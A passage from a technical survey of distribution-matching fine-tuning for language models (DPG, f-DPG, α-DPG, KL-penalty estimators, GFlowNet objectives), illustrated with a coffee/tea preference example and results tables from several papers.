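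DPG matched the whole target much less well. Estimated forward KL was 0.39 for the untrained model, 0.74 after DPG without the baseline, and 0.33 with it. Training without the baseline therefore improved gender balance but moved the policy farther from the target overall. These estimates are rough. For a target that combines gender balance with a science requirement, the same calculation gives the untrained model a distance of 0.00, which would mean it needed no training.

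### How DPG relates to reward maximization

Ordinary policy-gradient training multiplies ∇ ln policy(y) by a reward. DPG multiplies it by P(y)/policy(y), so in code the two look almost the same. Korbak and colleagues explain that DPG still doesn't maximize reward, because its "reward" changes with the policy, and maximizing the average would require another term in the gradient to account for that change. Maximizing the average of P(y)/policy(y) would also achieve nothing, because it is Z for every policy that can produce all the target's responses.

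The resemblance lets researchers borrow techniques such as baselines. KL-regularized training is more closely related because it also matches a target, but Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can't freely choose that target, for instance to balance genders. A corrected reward can still produce the right balance, but the developer must first solve for λ to find that reward.

For a pointwise constraint, both kinds of training are possible. These are their results for GPT-2 and the word "amazing":

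| Training | Outputs with the word (%) | KL from reference | Forward KL from target | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6.02 | 0.82 |
| Reward maximization | 100 | 78.39 | 134.31 | 0.96 |
| KL-regularized | 82 | 5.88 | 4.56 | 0.88 |
| DPG | 65 | 5.06 | 2.57 | 0.87 |
| DPG with baseline | 69 | 4.74 | 2.10 | 0.87 |

Reward maximization produced strings of "amazing" with little grammar. KL-regularized training satisfied the constraint more often than DPG with about the same diversity, but DPG came closer to the target, so the choice between them depends on the goal. Across ten tasks, six of them pointwise, adding the baseline improved constraint satisfaction in seven and brought the policy closer to the target in nine.

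KL-regularized training did much worse than DPG in one of Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, which rewarded very positive text. Two sentences made up 80% of the 10,000 outputs from KL-regularized training, while the sampled DPG outputs had no duplicates. With a yes/no reward, the KL-regularized optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among positive texts. The collapse therefore means that training did not reach that optimum, and it is little evidence about the objective itself.

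### Extending the method to prompts

The original GDC trains a model to generate text without a prompt. An assistant needs a different target for each prompt, and each target has its own Z. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) handles this with conditional DPG. At each step, the method draws a set of prompts, samples several responses to each, and estimates each prompt's Z by averaging P(y)/policy(y) over its responses. It then divides each response's weight by its prompt's Z.

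Skipping the division by Z only changes the size of the training steps when there is a single target, but with many prompts it changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the target keeps only responses that pass a filter, and half of the reference model's responses pass on one prompt but 1% pass on another. Without dividing by Z, the first prompt would count fifty times as much as the second.

Estimating Z from a few responses introduces a bias but limits the noise. Dividing the weights for a prompt by their average keeps each weight from exceeding the number of responses. In the 99.9/0.1 example, one tea among ten responses would get a weight of 9.8 instead of 300. However, if all ten responses are coffee, each gets a weight of 1, and the update pushes the policy toward coffee unless there is a baseline.

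Korbak and colleagues tested conditional DPG on small models from the T5 and GPT-Neo families:

- In translation from English to French, the model had to write number words as digits. It did so 0.6% of the time before training and about 70% afterward, with almost no loss of translation quality. Plain reward maximization learned to add all the digits at the end of the sentence.
- In summarization, each summary had to name at least four people, places or other entities, all of them from the source document. Conditional DPG increased the number of correct entities, and the summaries also became more similar to human-written ones. Using a single Z for all documents worked noticeably worse.
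- In code generation, the share of Python functions that compiled rose from about 40% to 65%. Here a single Z worked nearly as well, because Z varied less between prompts.

All of these constraints are pointwise. Korbak and colleagues left distributional constraints on prompted models to future work, so these results don't show that conditional DPG can produce a 70/30 split on a particular prompt. Producing one would require a separate λ for each prompt, or a model that predicts λ.

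### Work since the first experiments

The early experiments used models with just over 100 million parameters, yet a single GDC run could take three days on two graphics processors. Go and colleagues later extended DPG to other divergences and to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When they repeated the gender-balance test with an added science requirement, forward KL, the divergence DPG originally used, gave the worst results.

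More recent work has mostly used DPG for purposes other than matching population shares. Kruszewski and colleagues trained theorem provers toward the filtered reference model with a version of DPG that has an adjustable divergence. At low settings of the divergence parameter, it had the best coverage of the methods they compared, solving the most theorems when given many attempts. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes DPG as a way to train a *proposal*, a model that supplies samples for importance sampling. A proposal can match the target imperfectly because importance weights can correct its samples afterward, but a chat model that samples directly from its policy has no such correction.

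## Choosing the divergence to minimize

DPG minimizes forward KL, but almost the same training loop can minimize other measures of difference. Go and colleagues generalized it to *f-DPG*, which works with any f-divergence and any target whose weights a program can calculate. The choice of divergence influences whether an imperfect policy errs by dropping minority answers or by keeping bad ones.

### One gradient for every divergence

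An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D(policy || target) = Σ target(y) f(policy(y) / target(y))

Setting f(t) = −ln t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t ln t gives reverse KL. *Total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, has f(t) = |1 − t|/2. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* measures how far both distributions are from their average.

When policy(y) changes, its term in the sum changes at the rate f′(policy(y)/target(y)). The change in policy(y) itself is policy(y) ∇ ln policy(y), so the gradient is an average over the policy's own samples:

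average of f′(policy(y)/target(y)) ∇ ln policy(y)

Training moves against the gradient of the divergence, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient with −f′(policy/target) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call this term a *pseudo-reward*. Subtracting a baseline from it leaves the average update unchanged, as in DPG.

Suppose the target is 70% coffee and 30% tea, and the policy suggests coffee 95.5% of the time, which is the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1. The target's probability divided by the policy's is then 0.733 for coffee and 6.6 for tea. The reverse KL row of the table omits a constant because the baseline removes it.

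| Divergence | Pseudo-reward, with w = target/policy | Coffee | Tea | Tea, if the policy gives it once in 43,000 | A response the target excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w | 0.733 | 6.6 | 12,900 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | ln w | −0.310 | 1.887 | 9.47 | −∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ln(1 + w) − ln 2 | −0.143 | 1.335 | 8.77 | −0.693 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if w > 1, −0.5 if w < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

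All four divergences give tea a higher pseudo-reward than coffee, so all four push toward 70/30. With a step size of 1, the average update lowers coffee's log odds by 0.255 under forward KL, 0.095 under reverse KL, 0.064 under Jensen–Shannon and 0.043 under total variation. With only two responses and the average pseudo-reward as the baseline, the noise is proportional to the average update, so a different step size would make up for the difference. The shape of the pseudo-reward matters for real prompts, which have many possible responses.

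Forward KL uses the DPG weight as its pseudo-reward, which protects rare answers but makes training noisy. It also penalizes bad text only slightly, because an excluded response gets a pseudo-reward of 0, just 1 below the baseline. Reverse KL uses the logarithm of the weight, which shrinks the large values but makes the penalty for unlikely text extreme. A policy can avoid that penalty by producing only a few safe responses.

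The Jensen–Shannon pseudo-reward grows only logarithmically for responses the model samples too rarely, and it never falls below −0.693. Go and colleagues consider Jensen–Shannon a reasonable default. With total variation, the pseudo-reward doesn't depend on the size of the error, so outliers can't dominate a batch, but updates don't shrink near the target. For example, from a 71/29 split, an average update with a step size of 1 overshoots to 67/33, and the next one returns to 71/29.

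Total variation also depends heavily on the estimate of Z. If the estimate is half the true value, both ratios double, to 1.47 and 13.2. Coffee and tea then both get 0.5, so the push toward tea disappears. Reverse KL doesn't need Z, because ln Z adds the same constant to every response's pseudo-reward.

### When the model can't represent the target

All of these divergences have the same optimum if the model can represent the target. If it can't, they can have different ones.

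Imagine a policy that answers two prompts but can't tell them apart. For one prompt the target is 70/30. The other comes from people allergic to tea, so its target is 100% coffee. The policy has to use a single split for both, and the best split under each divergence is:

- Forward KL gives 85/15, the average of the two targets, so it suggests tea to an allergic person 15% of the time.
- Jensen–Shannon gives about 89/11.
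- Reverse KL gives 100/0, because any chance of tea makes the divergence infinite for the second prompt.
- Total variation is indifferent between all splits from 70/30 to 100/0.

Minimizing forward KL keeps the minority answer but also produces some bad responses. Minimizing reverse KL avoids those bad responses by dropping the minority answer. A language model doesn't usually confuse two prompts this completely, but it can fail to represent a target for subtler reasons.

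### The experiments on GPT-2 and T5

In 2023, Go and colleagues compared the four divergences on thirteen tasks, mostly with GPT-2 small. They use "alignment" to mean how well the outputs satisfy the stated preference.

In one task, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a text was positive, with β = 0.1. The target therefore multiplied each text's reference probability by the tenth power of the classifier's probability. Minimizing reverse KL produced the most positive text, but the tuned model had low entropy and moved far from the reference model. This method reduced reverse KL more than any other did, but failed to minimize forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training with any of those three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

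Another group of tasks required the text to contain a particular word, ranging from "amazing", which GPT-2 used in about one text in 1,000, to "Wikileaks", which it used in about one in 125,000. Forward KL did worst on these tasks, even when the researchers measured success by forward KL. They suspect its noisy pseudo-rewards caused this.

Another task, closer to matching proportions, used a classifier that scores how favorably a text speaks of a group. GPT-2's text about Muslims initially scored, on average, 0.677 times as high as its text about Christians. The target was equal scores, and training raised the ratio to 0.801 on average, closing a little over a third of the gap. Total variation did poorly because its pseudo-rewards are noisiest when the model is close to the target, as it was at the start of training. On the T5 summarization task from the conditional DPG experiments, Jensen–Shannon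 came closer to the target than forward KL.

Across these tasks, reverse KL tended to give high alignment and low diversity, while forward KL tended to do the opposite. Jensen–Shannon always gave one of the best trade-offs between alignment and diversity. Larger GPT-2 models scored better on the positivity task under every divergence, but the ranking of the divergences hardly changed.

Go and colleagues also tested a model that could represent the target, because both had the same architecture. Under reverse KL, entropy dropped sharply at first, but the policy later recovered and covered the rest of the target. Forward KL still lagged behind. So the low diversity under reverse KL probably came in part from targets that GPT-2 couldn't represent, while forward KL's main problem was noise.

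### A dial between the two directions of KL

The *α-divergences* form a continuous family between forward and reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues use them in α-DPG, the method with which they trained theorem provers. Its pseudo-reward is

[(target/policy)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

At α = 0, this equals forward KL's pseudo-reward minus 1, and as α approaches 1, it approaches reverse KL's logarithm. At α = 0.5, the drinks get pseudo-rewards of −0.287 and 3.138.

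For training, Kruszewski and colleagues drop the division by 1 − α and cap the result at 10. Their target is the reference model restricted to correct proofs, which gives these pseudo-rewards:

| Proof | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Correct, but ten times too frequent | −0.82 | −0.002 |
| Correct, but ten times too rare | 4.62 | 0.002 |

At α = 0.999, the policy gets almost the same reward for every correct proof, so this setting is nearly plain reward maximization. At α = 0.25, a correct proof that the policy overuses scores almost as badly as a wrong one. The cap prevents extreme updates, and Kruszewski and colleagues report that training is unstable without it when α is 0.5 or less. In the drinks example, a 99.9/0.1 policy would give tea a pseudo-reward of 71 at α = 0.25, which the cap cuts to 10. The cap slows the policy's return to 70/30 but doesn't change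 that target.

In the α-DPG experiments, a 7-billion-parameter prover was trained on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. The GRPO baseline did much better than the starting model with one attempt per problem, but the starting model caught up by 16. For one problem, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times out of 16. α-DPG with α = 0.25 beat the starting model at every number of attempts and solved the most problems within 256. With α at 0.995 or above, α-DPG matched the reward-maximizing methods on a single attempt and usually had higher coverage. When α was 0.75 or higher, the starting model caught up with or overtook α-DPG as attempts increased.

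Training with GRPO or α = 0.999 made many medium problems easy, but the trained models failed all 256 attempts at some other problems that the starting model could solve. With α = 0.25, this happened on only three problems, but fewer problems became easier.

The main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so its collapse isn't evidence about the direction of KL. A version with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) also made only three problems unsolvable, though α = 0.25 did better across different numbers of attempts. The most informative comparison is between low and high α, because those runs used the same target but different divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from one task and one model. The evidence is about preserving correct proofs and doesn't show that α-DPG can reproduce people's preferences.

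### Why reverse KL can't aim at the filtered target

Dymetman (2026) offers a theory of these results in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Dymetman also co-wrote the f-DPG and α-DPG papers, so the theory isn't an independent check on them.

Suppose a verifier gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Plain reward maximization can't distinguish between a policy that repeats one correct answer and a policy that keeps the reference model's full variety of correct answers, because both score 1. A small KL penalty breaks the tie. If the reference model answers correctly with probability A, the distance from the filtered model to the KL-regularized target is

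KL(filtered || target) = ln [1 + ((1 − A)/A) exp(−1/β)]

This goes to zero as β shrinks. For the earlier theorem prover, with A = 0.08 and β = 0.1, it is only 0.0005.

Reverse KL is infinite in the same situation, because the target still gives wrong answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives every wrong answer some probability, so every such policy is infinitely far from the filtered model in reverse KL, and this divergence can't be used to tell which policy is closer. Forward KL and α-divergences with α below 1 stay finite, so they can be used to compare policies.

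On its own this matters little in practice, because with a small β a policy that matched the target would be nearly indistinguishable from the filtered model. The trouble starts when the model can't match it. To compare two policies, the KL-regularized objective uses

difference in accuracy − β × difference in KL from the reference model

With a small β, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. One of Dymetman's examples has five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy is 93% accurate and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. Another is 98% accurate but gives a single response 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.064, the repetitive policy scores better on the objective.

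Dymetman also trained a toy model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its last token equals its first, but the model chooses the third token based only on the second, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, three sequences had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%. For small β, the policy's total variation distance from the filtered model was 0.67, although the same kind of model can reach about 0.37.

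Minimizing forward KL does not make up for a model's limitations. The toy model with the lowest forward KL covered the filtered model's sequences much better, but it was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. Forward KL is therefore a poor choice when the first answer has to be correct.

The toy model could also collapse when Dymetman let it condition on both earlier tokens, which allowed it to represent the filtered model. Early in training, the pull toward correct answers was so strong that the policy collapsed onto a single sequence before it could learn the right proportions. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. So an objective with a good optimum can still produce a collapsed policy, depending on the path training takes.

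### Whether the target matters more than the direction

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible model can match both peaks of a two-peaked distribution by minimizing either reverse or forward KL. They reject the idea that reverse KL loses variety because it is mode-seeking. That idea draws on a textbook example in which a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. They attribute this result to the bell curve, which can't have two peaks.

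They also separate two uses of forward KL. DPG minimizes forward KL from an explicit target, but some reinforcement learning methods use it as a penalty for leaving the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) splits that penalized objective into a reward term and a term that imitates the reference model. Its optimum is

policy(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. For the drinks at β = 1, this gives 94.4/5.6, and reverse KL gives 95.5/4.5. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, training with this penalty doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. It needn't protect minorities the way DPG does.

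They attribute most collapses to the target distribution. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response about 10^43 times as likely as one that is equally likely under the reference model. When rewards are equal, forward and reverse KL penalties both preserve the reference model's proportions.

Their remedy, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), changes the target. It picks a good response z that the reference model finds likely, and gives every other response y above a quality threshold the reward

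r(z) + β ln [reference(z) / reference(y)]

MARA's correction cancels the reference model's bias, so all good responses become equally likely. If coffee and tea both pass the threshold, the target is 50/50. MARA therefore restores variety but doesn't reproduce a 70/30 preference. Because it equalizes whole texts, an answer that can be worded in more ways also gets more total probability.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single answer. With MARA, many runs came close to 50/50. On open-ended chat prompts, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave:

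| Training | Reward on test prompts | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, another reward-maximizing method | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds. The advantage in variety of MARA with reverse KL is therefore within the noise, and the gap between the two MARA versions isn't decisive either. One measure of variety, based on the meaning of the responses, was lower after every kind of training than before it.

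The number experiment doesn't fit their explanation perfectly. With equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model preferred, but the target can't explain any run that settled on 2. It also can't explain a complete collapse unless the reference model already strongly favored one number. Training must have added to the problem, as it did in Dymetman's toy model.

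The dispute is partly about what counts as variety. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the reference model's proportions among correct answers, and they conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be likely, so they consider a target that preserves a 90/10 bias to be a failure in itself. Neither 90/10 nor 50/50 would suit someone who needs a 70/30 split.

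Other papers disagree in similar ways. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked alternatives to reverse KL as a defense against collapse. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) also describes reverse KL as a central constraint on exploration, but credits it with stabilizing training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to maximizing the average reward, and treats the KL penalty only as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

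In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a 7-billion-parameter math model from its best checkpoint, which also served as the reference model. Penalties of up to β = 0.1 only delayed a decline on competition problems, while β = 1 stopped both the decline and any progress. Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL from the reference model but reduced forward KL much less, which they take as a sign that the policy was dropping solutions.

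Some gap between the two measures is normal, however, because forward KL also rises when a policy stops producing the reference model's wrong answers. If half of the reference model's answers are correct, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 keeps the correct ones in their original proportions and still has a forward KL of 4.3 and a reverse KL of 0.69. A better test would compare the policy with the reference model on correct answers only.

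For proportional sampling, GX-Chen and colleagues have the better argument, that the target matters more than the divergence, because no direction of KL penalty corrects a target of 95.5/4.5. But their argument about flexible models assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the theorem-proving results show that the divergence can matter a good deal when it doesn't. Their position has also become more moderate. In October 2025 they wrote that coverage depends mainly on the rewards, the reference model and β, but in the abstract of the 2026 conference version they describe the penalty as shaping both the target and the divergence that training minimizes.

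### How noise wears down variety

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, examine random error in the updates. Once a policy matches its target, the reverse KL update is exactly zero in every batch, because every log ratio is zero. Supervised training on samples from the target, which minimizes forward KL, still has noisy updates, because each batch over-represents some outputs by chance. Far from the target, the reverse KL update can be the noisier of the two, because log ratios become very large when the policy often produces text that is very unlikely under the target.

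Reverse KL has this advantage over forward KL training on samples from the target. DPG instead reweights samples from the policy, and with its baseline, its updates are also zero when the policy matches the target.

Noise does more damage when the target moves with the policy. Suppose a policy answers "coffee" 70% of the time and "tea" 30% of the time. Each round, it gives ten answers and then adopts the split among them. The average split stays at 70/30 because the errors average to zero. But the chance that two answers differ falls by a tenth each round, from 42% to 37.8% after one round and about 15% after ten. Eventually the policy always gives the same answer, with a 70% chance that it is coffee and a 30% chance that it is tea.

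Huang, Yan and colleagues call this *variance accumulation*. They prove that repeatedly training a model on its own samples lowers its expected entropy if entropy is concave in the parameters along every possible update. This condition is restrictive, since with two drinks and a single log-odds parameter it holds only while the majority drink stays below about 82%. They also observed the effect in language models, and suggest that it contributes to collapse in ordinary reinforcement learning, where equal rewards don't push the policy back to its earlier proportions. An explicit 70/30 target does, because tea's pseudo-reward rises as soon as tea becomes too rare.

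Their analysis also shows why falling entropy can be misleading. With a yes/no reward,

total entropy = entropy of being right or wrong + accuracy × entropy of correct answers + (1 − accuracy) × entropy of wrong answers

In their experiments, wrong answers had several times the entropy of correct ones. If the entropy is 30 for wrong answers and 10 for correct ones, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers total entropy from 24.6 to 14.5 without changing the variety of correct answers.

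They therefore propose a penalty that applies only to the proportions among correct answers. It takes ln(policy/reference) for each correct response and subtracts the average over the correct responses in the batch. A policy that makes every correct answer three times as likely incurs no penalty, but one that favors some of them over others does. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on math problems, this penalty with a weight of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.3, and reached higher accuracy. If the reference model already had the right proportions, this kind of penalty could help preserve them.

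### Errors in estimating the KL penalty

In KL-regularized training, the code may not minimize the divergence that the developer intended. An exact KL between two language models is a sum over every possible text, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common estimators. With r = reference/policy for each token, they are

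K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to reverse KL when the samples come from the current policy, and K3 is popular because it usually varies less. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Differentiating it can give a gradient that is wrong on average, even when the estimate itself is right on average, because it ignores how changing the policy changes which responses get sampled.

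For the drinks, take a policy at 95.5/4.5 and a reference model at 90/10. The penalty should lower coffee's log odds. The average push per unit of β, alongside what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models, is:

| Estimator | Place | Push on coffee's log odds | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | −0.037 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | +0.018 | Collapse |
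| K3 | Loss | −0.055 | Stable |

Only K1 in the reward has the gradient of reverse KL. K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. K3 is never negative, and it is large for any response whose probability under the policy differs greatly from its probability under the reference model. When the policy produces tea too rarely, K3 in the reward therefore penalizes tea and makes it even rarer.

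GRPO uses K3 in the loss, which in this example gives the gradient of forward KL. For longer responses, the same is true at each token, with the preceding text sampled from the policy. Studies that blame reverse KL for GRPO's collapse may therefore be blaming a penalty that GRPO doesn't apply. Huang, Wu and colleagues used K3 for their main results but found the same pattern with another estimator that gives the correct gradient. In the math experiments in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, where reverse KL beat forward KL, results also differed between K1 and K3, especially for forward KL.

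Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems. With K1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and Llama became unstable at every value they tried except 0.1. The correct gradient gave better results on math and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which weren't part of the training.

All four versions have biased gradients when the samples come from an older copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives importance weights that correct this bias, with different weights for forward and reverse KL. On long texts, these weights, like DPG's, can add too much noise for training to work.

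## Fine-tuning with GFlowNet objectives

A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, samples objects in proportion to a positive reward. The idea comes from scientific discovery, where a laboratory wants to test many different promising candidates rather than copies of the best one. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to fine-tune language models. When the policy generates its own training samples, the standard GFlowNet loss has the same average gradient as reverse KL, despite its different form. GFlowNet training differs mainly in that it can also use samples the policy didn't generate.

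### Trajectory balance

The name GFlowNet comes from an analogy with flowing water. Water enters at the empty response, and at each step the policy divides it among the possible next tokens. If the policy is right, the amount that reaches a finished response y equals its reward R(y), and the amount that enters, Z, is the sum of all the rewards. Molecules are more complicated because a chemist can assemble the same molecule in many orders, and the water from all these routes has to add up to one reward. A model that writes from left to right can produce a given string of tokens in only one way, so the amount that reaches y is Z × policy(y).

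*Trajectory balance* turns the requirement Z × policy(y) = R(y) into a loss by taking logarithms and squaring the difference:

[ln Z + ln policy(y) − ln R(y)]²

R(y) can be any positive weight, such as exp(r(y)), where r(y) is a reward-model score, or an energy-based target. Training fits Z along with the policy.

If the loss is zero for every response, then policy(y) = R(y)/Z for every y. Because the probabilities add up to one, Z must be the sum of all the rewards, so the policy samples exactly in proportion to R. Conversely, if the policy samples in proportion to R, setting Z to that sum makes the loss zero for every response.

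In the drinks example, let R be 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, so that Z = 1 and ln Z = 0. Suppose the policy is at the KL-regularized optimum of 95.5% coffee and 4.5% tea. The expression inside the brackets, called the *residual*, is then ln(0.955/0.7) = 0.31 for coffee and ln(0.0455/0.3) = −1.89 for tea. The residual is positive when the policy gives a response too often and negative when it gives it too rarely. The loss is the squared residual, which is 0.10 for coffee and 3.56 for tea. Setting R = exp(r) with rewards of 0.847 and 0 gives the same residuals, because Z becomes 10/3 and dividing R by Z gives 0.7 and 0.3 again.

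### The same gradient as reverse KL

The gradient of the loss for one response is 2 × residual × ∇ ln policy(y). If the responses come from the current policy and Z is correct, the average gradient is

2 Σ policy(y) ln [policy(y) / target(y)] ∇ ln policy(y)

Differentiating the reverse KL divergence gives the same sum without the factor of 2, plus the term Σ policy(y) ∇ ln policy(y), which is always zero. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence. An error in ln Z also has no effect on average, because it multiplies the same zero sum.

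With a step size of 1, the average update for the drinks lowers coffee's log odds by 0.191, twice the 0.095 for reverse KL. Trajectory balance trained on the model's own samples is therefore f-DPG with reverse KL and twice the step size. If R(y) = exp(r(y)), it also has the same target as preference-matching RLHF with its entropy bonus, and the same average update up to the factor of 2. It shares their weaknesses, including the excessive weight the softmax gives to nonsense.

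### Where the two differ in practice

The equivalence no longer holds when the responses come from a source other than the current policy. A perfect policy has zero loss on every response, so training can use any source that covers all of them, such as an older copy of the policy, a store of past responses or examples written by people. Unlike DPG, trajectory balance doesn't need importance weights for this. If half of each batch is coffee and half is tea, the 95.5/4.5 policy gets an average push of 1.82 instead of 0.19, because tea, which has a large residual, makes up half of the batch instead of 4.5%.

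The difference is greatest after a collapse. If a policy suggests tea once in 43,000 responses, a single update with a step size of 1, on a batch where half the responses suggest tea, would move it to about 77/23. Real language models won't recover this neatly because they don't have one adjustable number per drink, but the example shows why a store of minority responses could help.

Errors in Z matter much more with outside data, because they no longer cancel. In the half-and-half batch, setting ln Z too high by 2 almost entirely removes the push toward tea. Each prompt also has its own Z, so a model that answers many prompts must either predict Z from the prompt or be trained with an objective that doesn't need it. If the model can't represent the target distribution exactly, the source of the training responses affects which approximation it learns.

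The phrase "in proportion to reward" also leaves the temperature unspecified. FlowRL's target is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r(y)/β), with a temperature β of 1/15. (Zhu and colleagues write this as β = 15 because their β multiplies the reward.) With Bradley–Terry rewards, this temperature would turn a 70/30 preference into odds of about 330,000 to 1, before accounting for the reference model's probabilities. A GFlowNet objective with a target of this form protects minority preferences no better than standard RLHF does at the same β.

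### Sampling text that a language model can only score

Hu and colleagues wanted to sample from distributions that a language model can score but not generate from directly, such as the likely middles of a story whose ending the user supplies. Their reward was the probability a language model assigns to the text, sometimes raised to a power, and didn't use human preferences.

Their loss, *subtrajectory balance*, gives feedback at every token. A text could stop at any point, so a program can score each prefix as if it were complete. The flow through a prefix, multiplied by the policy's probability of stopping there, must equal the prefix's reward. This gives the flow without a separate estimate of Z:

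flow(prefix) = R(prefix) / policy(stop | prefix)

For every pair of positions in a text, the loss compares the flow at the later position with the product of the flow at the earlier position and the probabilities of the tokens in between. Each batch mixes responses from the current policy, the same policy at a different temperature, and a buffer of past responses.

In the most direct test of proportional sampling in this line of work, Hu and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. The KL divergence of its answers from a uniform distribution was 3.37, so they had about as much variety as an even choice among three or four numbers. Training with PPO taught the model to give valid numbers but left the skew in place, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet fine-tuning reduced the divergence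 to 0.0000975, measured on 512,000 samples. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training on random numbers would also have worked. The outputs were very short and the target was known exactly, so the result is good evidence about the objective but weaker evidence about long answers.

The sentence-continuation experiment used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and prompts from web pages. The reward was the model's probability for the next sentence raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1. This sharpens the distribution over whole sentences, an effect that lowering the token-level temperature only approximates. For each prompt, the researchers drew eight sentences and recorded the highest likelihood among them and the average distance between their embeddings. At low T, the trained model found more likely sentences than diverse beam search, the strongest of the ordinary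 search methods. Giving beam search five times as many candidates closed the gap in likelihood, but its sentences remained much less varied.

In the infilling experiment, a GPT-2 Large model saw the first three sentences and the last sentence of a five-sentence story and had to write the fourth. The GFlowNet version trained on 900 stories, and the researchers tested it on 100 others:

| Method | Similarity to the human sentence (BERTScore) | GPT-4 rating |
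|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |

Both text experiments measure quality, and the first also measures variety, but neither tests whether sentences appear in proportion to their reward. A model that writes one good sentence per story could still get a high similarity score.

Outside data can help GFlowNet training, as in an arithmetic experiment by Hu and colleagues. GPT-J had to solve additions and subtractions step by step with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The researchers put 50 worked examples in the buffer and trained the model only on problems with three or four numbers. With GFlowNet training, it solved 95% of problems with three numbers and 41% of those with five. Supervised fine-tuning reached 72% and 13%, and PPO reached 31% and 6%. PPO found sequences that received a high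 reward from the language model but weren't valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues still describe exploration as an open problem for harder reasoning.

### Training on preference data

*GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) applies a GFlowNet loss to human comparisons. Like DPO, it trains on a fixed dataset, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. It uses *detailed balance*, which compares the flow at each prefix with the flow one token later. The log reward of a token is its log probability under the reference model, plus a small bonus where the reference model would be likely to stop. At the end of the response, the method adds a term for whether the annotator preferred that response.

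This last term is poorly suited to proportional sampling because it treats each comparison as certain, with a preference probability of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so an implementation has to use a finite penalty, M, instead. With a squared loss, a response that annotators sometimes choose and sometimes reject is fitted to its average log reward. In the drinks example, this term averages −0.3M for coffee and −0.7M for tea, so the comparisons multiply the reference odds by exp(0.4M). That factor equals 7/3, the ratio of people's choices, only if M is about 2.1. The split therefore depends on an arbitrary constant as well as on people's choices, and it keeps the reference model's bias.

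Kwon and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on 170,000 dialogue comparisons and 90,000 summarization comparisons. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer, and the average distance between embeddings measured diversity. For dialogue, the results were:

| Method | Sampling temperature | Win rate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
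| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
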